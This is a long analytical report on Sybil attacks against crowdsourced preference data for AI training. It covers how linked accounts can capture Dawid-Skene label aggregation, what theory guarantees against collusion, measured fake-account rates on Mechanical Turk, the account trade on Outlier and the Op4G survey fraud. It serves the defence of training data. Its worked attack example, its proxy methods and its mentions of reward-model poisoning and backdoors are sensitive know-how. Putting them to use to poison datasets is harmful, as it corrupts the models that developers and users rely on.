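This version is simplified. The full method uses the probability that each label is correct instead of choosing one label at every pass. An annotator with an estimated accuracy of 75% gets a weight of 1.10, one with 95% gets 2.94, and one who performs at chance gets zero. Below 50% the weight is negative, so votes from someone who is nearly always wrong count in reverse and become useful.

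The Dawid-Skene method often improves on majority voting. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) tested both on 800 yes-or-no questions about whether one sentence follows from another. With five labels per question, the majority was right 84.5% of the time and Dawid-Skene 89.9%. With only two, Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than the majority, at 75.7% against 76.9%.

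These gains depend on the model's assumption that annotators make their mistakes independently of one another, which Ma and Olshevsky (2020) explain in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*. Under that assumption, two people who almost always agree must almost always be right. Linked accounts violate it because they can agree on wrong labels when the same operator controls them.

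Suppose the same five accounts label every comparison, and one operator controls two of them. The operator labels honestly and is right 75% of the time, as are the other three annotators, but always enters the same vote on both accounts. The provisional label then matches the operator's vote unless the other three all vote the other way, which happens in 11.7% of comparisons. The linked accounts therefore start with an estimated accuracy of 88.3%, compared with 74.2% for the other annotators.

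These figures give each linked account a weight of 2.02 and each honest annotator a weight of 1.06. The linked accounts now have a total weight of 4.04, more than the other three annotators' 3.17. From the second vote onwards the operator decides every label, and by the next estimate the linked accounts appear 100% accurate. The operator can now choose the wrong answer on a few vaccine questions and win all of them. Under a simple majority, the same two accounts would have won 57.8%.

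An operator who voted wrongly on everything would fare much worse. Three honest annotators who are each right 75% of the time agree often enough to outweigh the linked accounts on the second vote. The linked accounts would then match only about 16% of the labels, and their votes would start to count as evidence for the opposite label. Dawid-Skene estimation protects against crude sabotage but can benefit a patient operator. The example is extreme, because two linked accounts in a real project would seldom share every task, but the same bias appears wherever they share many.

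Other methods that infer reliability from the labels have similar trouble. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) attacked two of them and produced large errors on a sentiment-rating task when 10% of the workers were malicious. Ueda and colleagues propose giving less weight to annotators who answer unusually often, and report that this made results more robust to spammers and colluding workers. An operator could probably weaken that protection by spreading the work over enough accounts to keep each one's activity ordinary.

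### What theory can guarantee, and on what assumptions

*Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) states that nobody can detect collusion without ground-truth labels. Other theorists have reached similar conclusions about detection from the labels alone, but a small number of trusted labels can make detection possible.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider a manager who uses many raters to pick the best items from a large collection. A fraction α of the raters are reliable. The rest, who may be the majority, can do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. The manager also rates a few items.

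One method looks for groups of raters with similar tastes. Since the reliable raters roughly agree, they form one group containing at least a fraction α of all raters. There can't be more than 1/α separate groups of that size, so the manager can compare each one with ratings he or she made personally and keep the group that matches best.

The personal ratings are essential when reliable raters may be in the minority. Without them, an operator could create a false group that is as consistent as the honest one and has the same pattern of small disagreements, but favours different items. No one could tell from the two groups' ratings alone which group was real.

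Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability, the manager can select a set of items whose average quality is at most ε below that of the best set. Suppose there are as many items as raters, a share α of the raters are reliable, and the manager wants to select a share β of the items. Each rater must then supply a number of ratings proportional to 1 / (βα³ε⁴), and the manager a number proportional to 1 / (βε²) times a logarithmic factor. Neither number grows with the size of the crowd.

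The result bears directly on Sybil attacks because α is the fraction of accounts that are honest. If an operator opens one false account for every honest one, α falls from 1 to 0.5, and each rater has to do eight times as much work for the same guarantee. The required work keeps rising as false accounts are added, but the guarantee still holds when they outnumber the honest ones.

It rests on several assumptions that a preference dataset may not meet:

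- Reliable raters make independent errors, so a shared chatbot or a misleading instruction would violate the assumption even without an attacker.
- The manager assigns items at random, which rules out annotators who choose their own tasks.
- Reliable raters broadly share the manager's ranking, whereas on contested topics honest people may not.
- Each item gets many ratings, while many preference datasets have one label per comparison.

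The workload for each rater is also large. For α = β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 160,000 before multiplying by an unknown constant. Steinhardt and colleagues say that this part of their result can probably be improved. The result shows that a small amount of trusted labelling can help a great deal in principle, but a developer can't use it to set a budget.

According to Ma and Olshevsky, an earlier method by Kleindessner and colleagues tolerates colluding adversaries making up nearly half of the workforce, but only if most annotators label most tasks. Ma and Olshevsky's own method doesn't need that condition. It estimates each annotator's skill from their agreement with others who share their tasks, and discards the most extreme estimates at each step. It works if each honest annotator shares tasks with only a limited number of adversaries, but an operator who can open accounts freely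 may exceed that limit.

When there are two possible labels, the method in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) needs only five honest annotators, however many adversaries there are. But those annotators must differ from one another and err independently, and the method assumes that adversaries never see honest answers. That last assumption fails on a site that displays its vote totals, because a Sybil operator can see them.

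### Careless clicking through many accounts

Some operators open many accounts and click through tasks without reading them. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) treats such low-quality Sybil workers, who compete for tasks to make a profit, as a common category of fraud. The errors across one operator's accounts are not independent, because the same person's habits produce them, even though the operator isn't trying to poison the data.

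If the operator clicks at random, the harm to the model is usually small. Two thousand random labels among 40,000 amount to 1,000 flips, or 2.5% of the dataset, which shrinks an average preference by 5%. Random clicking does more harm to a panel's majority vote if the operator saves time by entering the same random choice on two accounts. If the panel's other three annotators are honest and each wrong 25% of the time, the majority is wrong in 29.7% of comparisons, compared with 22.7% when two unconnected people click at random.

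The developer will also overestimate how much evidence the data contains. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of labels from one person, and ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two of them. Dividing the total number of labels by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent labels that would be equally informative.

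Suppose ρ is only 0.01 and the 2,000 labels come from twenty accounts with 100 labels each. If the accounts belong to twenty different people, the design effect is 1.99 and the effective sample is about 1,005 labels. If they all belong to one person, m is 2,000, the design effect is about 21, and the effective sample falls to 95. In that case, a developer who counts accounts as people would overestimate the effective sample by a factor of about ten.

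Careless labelling can also bias a reward model unintentionally. A labeller who always picks the answer on the left does little systematic harm if the page shuffles the order. But some labellers save effort by always picking the longer answer, which they can spot at a glance, and this trains the reward model to favour length. Twenty accounts doing this will all push the model the same way, even if their operator only wants to be paid.

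## Measured prevalence of fake and linked accounts on Mechanical Turk and similar platforms

Researchers have studied fake accounts mostly on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the open crowdsourcing platform where Bai and colleagues collected much of their preference data. Amazon launched it in 2005. TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* reports that the company first built it to help label products in its own online shop. Workers typically earned a few cents per task. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), who relied on the site as a full-time job, lists surveys, content moderation and AI training among the tasks and writes that the site once had more than 500,000 registered workers. That figure counts accounts rather than people, and in 2018 only about 2,000 workers were active at any moment.

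According to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk*, Amazon tried in 2018 to market the site as a source of AI training data. Amazon stopped admitting new customers on 30 July 2026, then announced that Mechanical Turk would close permanently on 30 September 2026. The site has since closed. AlternativeTo's *Amazon Mechanical Turk will permanently close on September 30, 2026* (2026), a news item on a software directory, reports that transaction histories will remain available until 28 January 2027. Developers who may want to check an old dataset for linked accounts will need to save those records before then.

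The measurements matter because researchers still use the datasets, even though the platform is gone. Cho and colleagues, for example, used Anthropic's 2022 data in experiments published in 2026.

Published rates of bad accounts or bad data on Mechanical Turk range from about 5% to almost 90%, mainly because some researchers counted workers who hid their location, while others counted suspicious network addresses or poor answers. In *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?*, Wang, Jui and Thorpe (2025) counted accounts that seemed to have the same operator, which is the relevant measure for a Sybil attack.

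### Workers who hid their location

Tasks restricted to Americans tended to pay better, which gave workers elsewhere a reason to pose as Americans. They could do so by working through a virtual private server (VPS), a rented remote computer that hides its user's location.

In the summer of 2018, researchers noticed a surge of nonsensical survey answers on Mechanical Turk, and many blamed bots. A group of political scientists then reexamined 37 of their own surveys, which had attracted about 24,600 respondents since 2013. The surveys had asked for workers in the United States with at least 95% of their previous tasks approved. The group checked respondents' IP addresses and found that about 20% of those from summer and autumn 2018 had used a virtual private server (VPS) or a foreign address. The share had already passed 15% in April 2015.

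The same group then ran two new surveys with built-in quality checks. In the first, 96 of the 576 people who finished (16.7%) had a VPS or foreign address. The researchers checked whether respondents gave an age that matched their birth year, named a real city, and could describe what the survey had asked them to do. At least one check was failed by 2.8% of ordinary respondents, 23.9% of VPS users, and 32.0% of those with a foreign address but no VPS. In the second survey, about 26% of 1,440 respondents had a VPS or foreign address.

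Most of the respondents using virtual private servers (VPSs) seem to have been people rather than bots. They spent an average of 135 seconds on four questions about American politics that took ordinary respondents 30 seconds, probably because they were looking up the answers. In a separate test, a research company showed workers a picture of an eggplant, and a little over half of the VPS users called it a "brinjal", the usual word in Indian English.

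These figures measure hidden or foreign locations, not linked accounts. The method flags a worker in Caracas who has one account and a rented American IP address, but it can miss an operator in Ohio who runs twenty accounts from home. Some of the flagged accounts were probably linked, since an operator can use several VPS addresses to make accounts look unrelated. If 20% of respondents had hidden or foreign locations, one in five workers may have been abroad, or a much smaller number of people may have had many accounts each.

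### Suspicious and duplicate addresses

Another group of political scientists collected 2,000 survey responses on Mechanical Turk in August 2018 and checked whether each IP address was foreign, was on a blacklist of addresses with a record of abuse, or appeared more than once in their data. To catch people who answered as a joke or without reading, they also asked about rare traits and behaviour, such as having an artificial limb or belonging to a gang, and flagged anyone who reported at least two.

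| Warning sign | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Blacklisted address | 16% |
| Foreign address | 6% |
| Address that appeared more than once | 5% |
| Any of these, or no recorded address | About 20% |
| Two or more rare traits | 6% |
| Any warning sign | About 25% |

Many responses showed more than one sign, so the rows overlap. The researchers called the final 25% potentially untrustworthy, but only the 5% with duplicate addresses, about 100 responses, is direct evidence of linked accounts. If every duplicate address appeared exactly twice, there were about 50 pairs. Each pair could be one person with two accounts, a couple sharing an internet connection, or two students in the same dormitory. The researchers thought multiple accounts were the more likely explanation.

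A count of duplicate IP addresses may overstate or understate the number of linked accounts. It includes relatives who share a router and strangers who use the same VPS, but misses an operator who gives each account a different VPS address.

When the group repeated the exercise in 2020, after Amazon had introduced new restrictions, fewer IP addresses looked suspicious: about 12% in a June survey of 1,503 people and about 10% in a July survey of 409. But 21% of the July respondents reported two or more rare traits, up from 6% in 2018. About 17% also wrote the date with the day first, which is unusual in the United States. Some of them may have been immigrants, but others may have been abroad and using addresses that looked American. A fall in suspicious addresses can therefore mean that workers have become better at hiding their locations, rather than more honest.

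The researchers also required respondents in all three surveys to pass a test that uses mouse movements to detect bots, and everyone passed. Such a test can show that a person is present, but not whether that person has already taken the survey under another name.

### Poor answers

The highest figures come from researchers who counted unusable data. Wang and colleagues cite Marshall and colleagues (2023), who found that the unusable share of data from Mechanical Turk rose from 2.4% in 2013 to 88.8% in 2022. They also cite two studies by Dupuis and colleagues (2022). Only 12.4% of responses were usable in the study that required workers to have 50 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate, compared with 31.3% in the study that required 1,000 tasks and a 98% approval rate.

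A high approval rate doesn't reliably show good work. Many customers approved tasks in bulk because checking took time and rejecting a worker could bring a bad review on a site where workers rated customers. An operator could build a good record on several accounts this way, or buy accounts that already had one.

Poor answers and linked accounts are separate problems, since a tired person with one account can produce unusable data and a careful operator can produce good data from ten. Gadiraju and colleagues (2015) sorted untrustworthy workers on another platform, Crowdflower, into five types by behaviour, including "smart deceivers", who write answers designed to pass the checks, and people who try to help but fail a simple test question. One operator's accounts could belong to any of the five types.

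Marshall and colleagues suspected that one participant might be controlling several accounts, or that several participants were working together, because some answers were so alike. They raised this possibility for only two small clusters, and their 88.8% is not an estimate of linked accounts.

### Shared passwords

In 2022, Wang and colleagues ran two Mechanical Turk studies of new login systems. While preparing the data, they happened to notice that many accounts seemed to belong to the same people. They call the linked accounts "puppets" and their operators "puppeteers".

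The first study tested a system that helps people think of unusual passwords. The 558 participating accounts were all registered as American, with at least 500 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate. Each participant created a password and filled in a questionnaire, which took 5 to 10 minutes and paid $0.85. They could earn another $0.35 by logging in again later.

Numerous accounts had chosen the same password as another account. To rule out coincidence, the team looked up how common each shared password was in a collection of about 5.6 billion leaked passwords. They concluded that 193 of the 558 accounts, or 34.6%, belonged to 31 operators with between 2 and 57 accounts each. (Elsewhere in the paper the share appears as 33% and as 35.1%, but 193 divided by 558 is 34.6%.)

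The evidence is strongest for the largest group, whose 57 accounts shared a password that appears only about 22 times in the whole collection of leaked passwords, or about once in every 256 million. It is hard to believe that 57 unconnected people chose it independently. At 5 to 10 minutes per account, one person could have completed the first session on all 57 in roughly 5 to 10 hours and earned about $48.

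Smaller groups are sometimes less convincing. In one, 19 accounts share a password that makes up about one in 800 leaked passwords. If workers chose passwords as the people in the leaks did, fewer than one of the 558 accounts would be expected to have it. But workers may not bother to think of a good password for an 85-cent task, so 19 strangers could plausibly have chosen the same obvious one.

Six of the 31 groups used passwords more common than one in 100,000. Excluding all six lowers the total from 193 accounts to 147, or 26.3% of participants, and leaves the group of 57 intact. This exclusion is probably too strict, since some of those groups may well have had a single operator.

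The study's design might also have led different participants to choose the same password. The two experimental groups saw randomly generated content before choosing a password, and some participants might have copied a word from it. That can't explain most of the matches, because the control group saw no such content and shared passwords were common in all three groups (42%, 29% and 33%). An example password in the instructions would be a more serious problem, since everyone could have seen it. Wang and colleagues do not say whether participants were shown one.

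The count may also be too low, because an operator who used a different password for each account would not appear among the 193. The researchers could not confirm who owned the accounts because they did not have Amazon's registration records.

Wang and colleagues also looked for signs that bots were completing the tasks. A simple bot might scroll by exactly the same amount on every account, give identical answers to the multiple-choice questions, or never mistype a password. Only one operator, with three accounts, showed more than one such sign, and only one gave identical answers across accounts. The few who came back for the second session often forgot their passwords and made small mistakes, such as wrong capitalization. The team concluded that people were probably doing the work by hand.

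Wang and colleagues report that the operators of these accounts can easily pass attention checks because a person is reading the questions. The study's check asked participants whether they agreed that seven plus three equals eight. Wang and colleagues put another 127 accounts that failed it into a separate category, leaving 238 accounts (42.7%) that they considered valid.

Removing the linked accounts also changed the result of Wang and colleagues' password study. The difference in password strength between groups was not significant with those accounts included (p = 0.466) but became significant once they were removed (p = 0.002). Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that linked accounts can hide real effects, much as random label flips shrink a measured preference. However, the filter removed accounts based on their passwords, and the study's outcome was password strength, so some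 of the change may come from the filter itself.

### Shared PINs

The second study tested ways to help people memorise a four-digit PIN. Wang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups, and their server gave each participant a random PIN. The system saved the PIN in the participant's browser so that people who accidentally closed the page wouldn't get a new one. As an unintended result, anyone who came back in the same browser with a different Mechanical Turk account and was assigned to the same group received the same PIN again.

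More than half of the accounts shared a PIN with another account in their group, and the team classified all of them as linked. The paper's figures for this study are inconsistent, however:

- The number of participants is 698 in most places and 689 in others.
- The number of linked accounts is 384 (55%) in the table and 394 (about 56%) in the text.
- The table lists 384 linked and 317 valid accounts, which add up to 701.
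- The text identifies "at least 38" operators with 2 to 8 accounts each.

The last point is the most serious because 38 operators with at most eight accounts each could have no more than 304 accounts in total, or 43.6% of the participants. That leaves out at least 80 of the 384 supposedly linked accounts. Covering all 384 would take at least 48 groups of up to eight. The wording "at least" allows for more than 38 operators, but the paper gives no breakdown that would reconcile the figures.

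Coincidence explains very little of the result. If all 698 accounts had received independent PINs from the 10,000 possible, one would expect about six pairs to match by chance across the four groups, wrongly marking about 12 accounts as linked. A few of the smallest sets of linked accounts might therefore be accidental pairs, which could affect the count of operators but would barely change the total of nearly 400 linked accounts.

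A shared browser is a better innocent explanation. Relatives or internet café customers might use separate accounts on the same computer, and workers who rent the same remote computer could receive one another's saved PINs. These explanations are plausible for a pair of accounts but less so for a group of eight. A software fault could also, in principle, have given the same PIN to different browsers. The system wasn't designed to detect linked accounts, so it had no second signal to check the matches against.

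The method also misses many linked accounts. If an operator had two accounts, there was a 25% chance that both landed in the same group. With eight accounts, each had about an 87% chance of sharing its group with at least one of the others. Because the browser saved a separate PIN for each group, one large operator could also look like four smaller ones. An operator with 20 accounts, for example, would have about five in each group and would appear as four operators with about five accounts each. So the maximum of eight in this study does not contradict the maximum of 57 in the first.

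Wang and colleagues point out that the linked and inattentive accounts in the first study add up to 57%, close to the share of linked accounts in the second. This similarity is weak support for either number, because the inattentive accounts in the first study failed a simple addition question, which is no evidence that they shared an operator.

The first study is therefore more reliable. Its counts add up, it lists the size of every group, and many of the passwords are rare enough to make coincidence implausible. The second adds evidence that many participants opened the task in a browser that another account had already used, but its exact percentage deserves little weight. Both studies offered short tasks for less than a dollar, on one platform, in one year, so they don't give a general rate for Mechanical Turk or for crowdsourcing as a whole.

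### One large operator matters more than many small ones

The total of 193 linked accounts matters to a developer worried about wasted money and unreliable data, but the largest operator's share matters more for judging the risk of a deliberate attack. A single operator with 57 accounts can make them all choose the same answers, while 31 operators who only want to be paid have no reason to favour the same ones, so their choices may partly cancel out.

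The sizes of the groups in the first study were very uneven:

| Accounts per operator | Operators | Accounts in total | Share of all 558 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 26 | 4.7% |
| 3–5 | 10 | 41 | 7.3% |
| 7–8 | 5 | 37 | 6.6% |
| 13 | 1 | 13 | 2.3% |
| 19 | 1 | 19 | 3.4% |
| 57 | 1 | 57 | 10.2% |

The median operator had three accounts, about 0.5% of the participants. Eight operators had more than 1%, and only one had more than 5%, roughly the poisoning rate at which Rando and Tramèr's backdoor survived training. An operator with 10.2% of the accounts would supply 10.2% of a preference dataset if every account contributed the same number of comparisons.

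The difference is even larger when several annotators label each comparison. Suppose a developer draws three accounts at random from the 558 for each comparison and takes the majority label. The operator with 57 accounts would control the majority on about 2.9% of comparisons. If all 193 linked accounts belonged to one operator, that figure would be 27.6%. Using the published 34.6% as a single attacker's share in a threat model would therefore overstate the danger almost tenfold in this case.

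The share would also depend on the size of the project. If the operator had only 57 accounts, those accounts would have made up 1.1% of a study with 5,000 participants. But each account could enter the password study only once, whereas preference projects often accept many labels from each account. In the earlier example of 40,000 comparisons with a cap of 100 labels per account, 57 accounts could supply 5,700 comparisons, or 14% of the dataset. Completing 5,700 labels instead of 57 short questionnaires may be too much work for one person but not for a group.

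Wang and colleagues suggest that some "puppeteers" may hire people from regions with lower wages rather than do all the work themselves. For an attack, this matters only if the workers choose their own answers. An employer who tells ten people which answers to prefer has the same influence as one person with ten accounts, while one who just collects their pay may affect the labels only by encouraging haste.

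Neither study contains evidence that the operators wanted to influence the results. A password questionnaire offers little to manipulate, and the payments are a sufficient motive. The largest group shows that an operator whose accounts have good records could probably obtain a tenth of the places in a small paid project with ordinary entry requirements. Some preference projects had stricter requirements, such as the "Masters" qualification that Bai and colleagues used, and the study does not test whether an operator could meet them on 57 accounts.

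### Other platforms

Mechanical Turk did worse than its competitors on most measures. The political scientists who studied suspicious addresses also examined older data from other researchers, and found that about 18% of responses in two Mechanical Turk surveys from 2015 came from such addresses, compared with about 4% in a 2015 survey by a commercial panel company now called Dynata. In surveys from 2019 and 2020 on Lucid, another commercial panel, the rate was about 2%, less than a fifth of Mechanical Turk's rate in 2020.

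One likely reason is that a panel company surveys the same respondents repeatedly and can combine weak signs of dishonesty from many surveys, while a researcher who uses Mechanical Turk twice a year sees each worker once. This could also make linked accounts easier for the panel company to catch, but a low rate of suspicious addresses does not prove that a panel has few linked accounts.

Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), cited by Wang and colleagues, compared five sources of research participants. They counted a respondent as high-quality only if the person paid attention, gave meaningful answers, remembered earlier information, worked at a plausible pace, and had a unique address and location. The rate was 67.9% on Prolific, 62.0% on CloudResearch (a company that provides tools and participants for online research), 53.2% on Qualtrics and 26.4% on Mechanical Turk. Respondents could fail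 through carelessness as well as duplicate addresses, so the 32.1% who failed on Prolific is not a measure of linked accounts there.

Wang and colleagues leave a study of linked accounts on Prolific to future work and warn against assuming that newer platforms are free of the problem just because their data look better. They also point out that platforms have a conflict of interest because they earn fees from every completed task, no matter who completes it. That may help explain why the available counts come from customers who found shared passwords and addresses by chance, even though the platforms hold better records.

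The measurements are even less informative about the companies that now supply much of the preference data. The Decoder reports that AI developers tend to use specialised suppliers such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which employ vetted experts, and TechRadar also names Mercor and Prolific as competitors that recruit people to train AI models. None of the studies above covers Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor. Vetting should make a second account harder to get, but a rate measured on Mechanical Turk can't show how much harder.

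The figures are also old, with the newest from 2022. Wang and colleagues found people working by hand that year, but they expect operators to turn to software that reads a questionnaire, gets answers from a language model and fills them in. This would remove much of the labour that limits how many accounts one person can use to label preferences.

### The measurements side by side

The years below are those in which researchers collected the data, except for Douglas and colleagues, where the year is that of publication.

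| Study | Year | What the researchers counted | Result | What it says about linked accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of 37 Mechanical Turk surveys | 2013–2018 | VPS or foreign addresses | About 20% in summer and autumn 2018 | Little: hidden location is not shared ownership |
| Survey of 2,000 Mechanical Turk responses | 2018 | Suspicious addresses and implausible answers | About 25%, of which duplicate addresses were about 5% of all responses | Only the 5% is relevant, and households or VPS users may explain some of it |
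| Two further surveys by the same group | 2020 | Suspicious addresses | About 12% in June and 10% in July | Little: most signs concern location or past abuse |
| Lucid surveys | 2019–2020 | Suspicious addresses | About 2% | Suggests fewer crude duplicates, but not how many operators hide better |
| Marshall and colleagues | 2013–2022 | Unusable Mechanical Turk data | A rise from 2.4% to 88.8% | Almost nothing, apart from two suspicious clusters |
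| Douglas and colleagues | 2023 | Respondents who met every quality standard | 67.9% on Prolific, 62.0% on CloudResearch, 26.4% on Mechanical Turk | Little: address checks are mixed with tests of attention |
| Wang and colleagues, passwords | 2022 | Accounts with the same password | 193 of 558 (34.6%), with 57 (10.2%) in the largest group | Direct but unconfirmed evidence, strongest for rare passwords |
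| Wang and colleagues, PINs | 2022 | Accounts with the same saved PIN | 384 or 394 of 698 (55–56%) | Evidence of shared browsers, with totals that do not agree |

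## The trade in accounts on AI-labelling platforms

The public evidence about companies that sell training data to AI developers comes from reporters, internal documents and a court case rather than measurements. Much of it concerns Scale AI and its platform Outlier, which hires people around the world to do training tasks from home. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, by the reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people buy, sell and rent accounts on Outlier and competitors such as CrowdGen and Prolific.

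This market could save the operator of a Sybil attack the work of inventing identities, because an account that someone else opened carries a real person's name, phone number and identity document. But most people who want such an account seem to have a simpler reason than running a Sybil attack.

### Why people rent accounts

Outlier bases pay on what is customary in each worker's country, so a worker in Kenya earns much less than one in Canada. One seller told the reporters that his European account paid $35 an hour. Another person offered to sell them an Indian account for only $25. Few buyers want Indian accounts because they pay so little.

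A Kenyan worker who wants to register as a Canadian needs a Canadian resident to open the account, because Outlier asks for an address, a phone number, an identity document and tax details. The two then split the pay. When the reporters posed as an account owner and offered 40% of the earnings, one applicant called the offer "not bad" but said that the Canadian whose account he used gave him 50%. At $35 an hour, an even split would give the worker and the owner $17.50 each, though only the worker would do the tasks.

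The worker also has to appear to be in the right country. Platforms can easily recognise a commercial virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through another computer, because its IP addresses are well known. Workers therefore use residential proxies, which send traffic through an ordinary home connection.

Other workers rent accounts because a platform has shut them out. Remotasks, another Scale platform, stopped operating in Kenya in March 2024, which may be why all six people who offered to work on the reporters' supposed account were Kenyan. Scale has also barred people in some countries from certain projects to reduce cheating. These bans exclude honest workers as well as dishonest ones, and probably lead some of both to buy or rent accounts.

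The trade in accounts is older than AI training. Food couriers and Uber drivers also rent out their accounts, often to migrants who have no legal right to work. Fortune (2025) found an Uber Eats account offered for as little as $65.

### When a rented account becomes part of a Sybil attack

Suppose a mathematician in Nairobi rents one Canadian account and labels every comparison with care. The platform has the wrong identity and location for her, but this is not a Sybil attack, because she labels through only one account and her preferences are not counted twice. A developer who wanted Canadian opinions has still not received them, and one who paid for labellers with a particular degree may not have received what they paid for either.

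Relatives sometimes share a single account and take turns at the tasks. The platform then counts too few people instead of too many.

Renting leads to a Sybil attack only when one person works through several accounts. Rented accounts are well suited to this because twenty accounts opened by twenty real people would pass a check for forged or repeated identity documents, even if one person now uses them all.

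Teams of workers are harder to classify. A man using the name Mugo told the AlgorithmWatch reporters that he managed a team of workers in Kenya and that Outlier had blocked his 40 accounts. If 40 workers each used one account, the labels reflected the judgments of 40 people, unless Mugo told them what to choose. In the earlier example with a cap of 100 labels per account, 40 accounts could supply 10% of the dataset.

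Nobody has confirmed Mugo's figure. He also claimed to be a project leader at Remotasks, which the reporters thought unlikely because the company had left Kenya. If the figure is right, one person can gather dozens of accounts, and Outlier can find them. Mugo did not know how Outlier had found his, though he was sure that his proxies were not the cause.

An Outlier spokesperson told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that the company also watches for suspicious behaviour. The spokesperson did not directly answer whether Outlier can be certain that the person who signed up is the person doing the work. For rented accounts, this is the question that matters. (The privacy group noyb has since filed complaints about Outlier's tracking and identity checks, which Scale rejects, according to Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*.)

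### What buyers actually get

The AlgorithmWatch reporters tested the market from three sides: as someone lending an identity, as a buyer, and as an owner looking for workers.

In the first test, a reporter posed as a Spanish resident called Bartolome in a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. A man using the name Felix, with a Kenyan phone number, offered to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. Felix entered Bartolome's details through a Spanish residential proxy, and Outlier sent a text message to Bartolome's phone. The next step required a photo of Bartolome's identity document, and the reporters stopped there.

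The test shows that a stranger could start an application in someone else's name and reach the document check, but not whether the account would have opened. A willing accomplice might well have passed the check, since a genuine document would have matched the name and phone number on the form. Felix said he obtained ten working accounts a day, but he had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

In the second test, another man with a Kenyan number, who called himself Rehan, offered Bartolome a ready-made account and a proxy for $70. After Bartolome paid, Rehan asked for another $30 for a "fraud extension", received it, and then demanded $50 more. The reporters refused. They had spent $100 without receiving the account or any evidence that he had one to sell.

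The third test produced the best evidence that accounts change hands. The reporters, using the name Tudor, advertised for people to work on an Outlier account. One applicant showed them a Canadian account that he said he had used the previous week. Another sent images from an Italian account, with dates, project names and the address of his proxy. The images could have been faked, but these two men were applying for work and had less to gain from inventing an account than Rehan did.

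In an article excerpted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*, Business Insider reported finding at least 100 Facebook groups that offered access to AI training accounts, some real and some fake. Meta removed about 40 "groups and pieces of content" after the reporters alerted it. That total includes individual posts, so Meta may have closed far fewer than 40 groups.

The number of groups is a poor guide to the number of accounts sold, because one group could arrange hundreds of deals while another might contain only swindlers like Rehan. Business Insider reports that Scale's internal documents describe a struggle over several years with fraudulent and duplicate accounts. This evidence is more useful for judging Sybil attacks, because it comes from the platform itself and a duplicate account normally means that one person has at least two. But the excerpt gives no number, so it can't be compared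 with the rates measured on Mechanical Turk.

### False work in a Google project

People using traded accounts may still produce good labels. Evidence of bad work comes from internal Scale documents that the business magazine Inc. obtained. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises Inc.'s findings about "Bulba Experts", a project in which Scale was supposed to hire specialists to help train Google's AI systems.

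Between March 2023 and April 2024, according to the documents, contributors flooded the project with spam, which included gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by a chatbot. Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers got paid because it was almost impossible to catch them all. A former manager who reviewed the work recalled that Scale once assigned 800 spammers to the team, and said nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees the customer required.

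Scale's countermeasures were crude. In memos, it told staff to reject or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. It also advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text from ChatGPT.

Most of this is evidence of careless or dishonest work, not of linked accounts. The 800 spammers may have been 800 people or far fewer. Inc.'s closest evidence of a Sybil attack is its report that some people whom Scale had removed came back through a VPN. If they returned under new names, they would have had several accounts in succession. That would get around a ban or a cap, but it would not give anyone two votes on the same comparison at once.

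Scale disputes the story. A spokesperson called it full of inaccuracies and said the documents showed "clear safeguards" that removed spam before customers received anything. The spokesperson did not deny that people submitted spam, so that part of the account is fairly secure. It is unclear whether any spam reached Google. The former contractors believe some went undetected, but that does not show what happened to it afterwards. Landymore wonders whether it made Google's AI search summaries worse, but offers no evidence.

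Preference labels would probably be harder to clean than the spam in these documents. A reviewer can recognise a paragraph of gibberish without knowing who wrote it, but can't distinguish a careless choice between two answers from a considered one by the label alone.

### A supplier that faked its own respondents

In the best-documented case of organised fraud with false respondents, the companies that sold the data ran the fraud. Op4G, a market research company in New Hampshire, and Slice, a successor that several Op4G staff joined, sold survey answers. Customers believed that each answer came from a different member of the public. In April 2025, US prosecutors announced charges against eight people for selling fabricated data.

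Ryan Stoudt, a senior sales executive first at Op4G and then at Slice, accepted the prosecutors' description of the scheme in the *Plea Agreement* (2025) in the U.S. District Court, District of New Hampshire. The scheme began in 2014, when managers agreed to increase revenue by making up survey data. They recruited employees, relatives and friends to take the same surveys repeatedly while posing as ordinary respondents. The managers called these recruits "ants" and paid them for each survey. The ants lived in the United States and in countries such as Serbia, India and Brazil.

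Managers sent round a spreadsheet with one tab for each ant. Every tab held unique links to the same survey, so an ant who used ten links would look like ten respondents. The managers then sometimes mixed the false answers with genuine ones, which they called "scrambling the eggs".

Customers threw out surveys that were finished too quickly or came repeatedly from one IP address, and they used screening questions to exclude people outside the target group. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, in *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy*, the managers told the ants how to answer the screening questions and how long to stay on a survey, and encouraged them to hide their IP addresses with a VPN.

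In a March 2020 email, Stoudt told colleagues about a survey of adults with psoriasis or a related form of arthritis. It needed 10,000 completed responses, divided among four treatment histories. He had tried the survey himself and expected it to take two or three minutes. He noted that the quotas applied to "the response, not the respondent", which presumably meant that one ant could claim to be taking a drug in one response and to have stopped taking it in the next.

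The two companies billed customers more than $10 million between 2014 and early 2025 for work that included fabricated data. Such work helped bring in about 90% of their revenue over the last six years of the scheme. A single project could contain both genuine and fabricated answers, so this figure is not the share of answers that were false.

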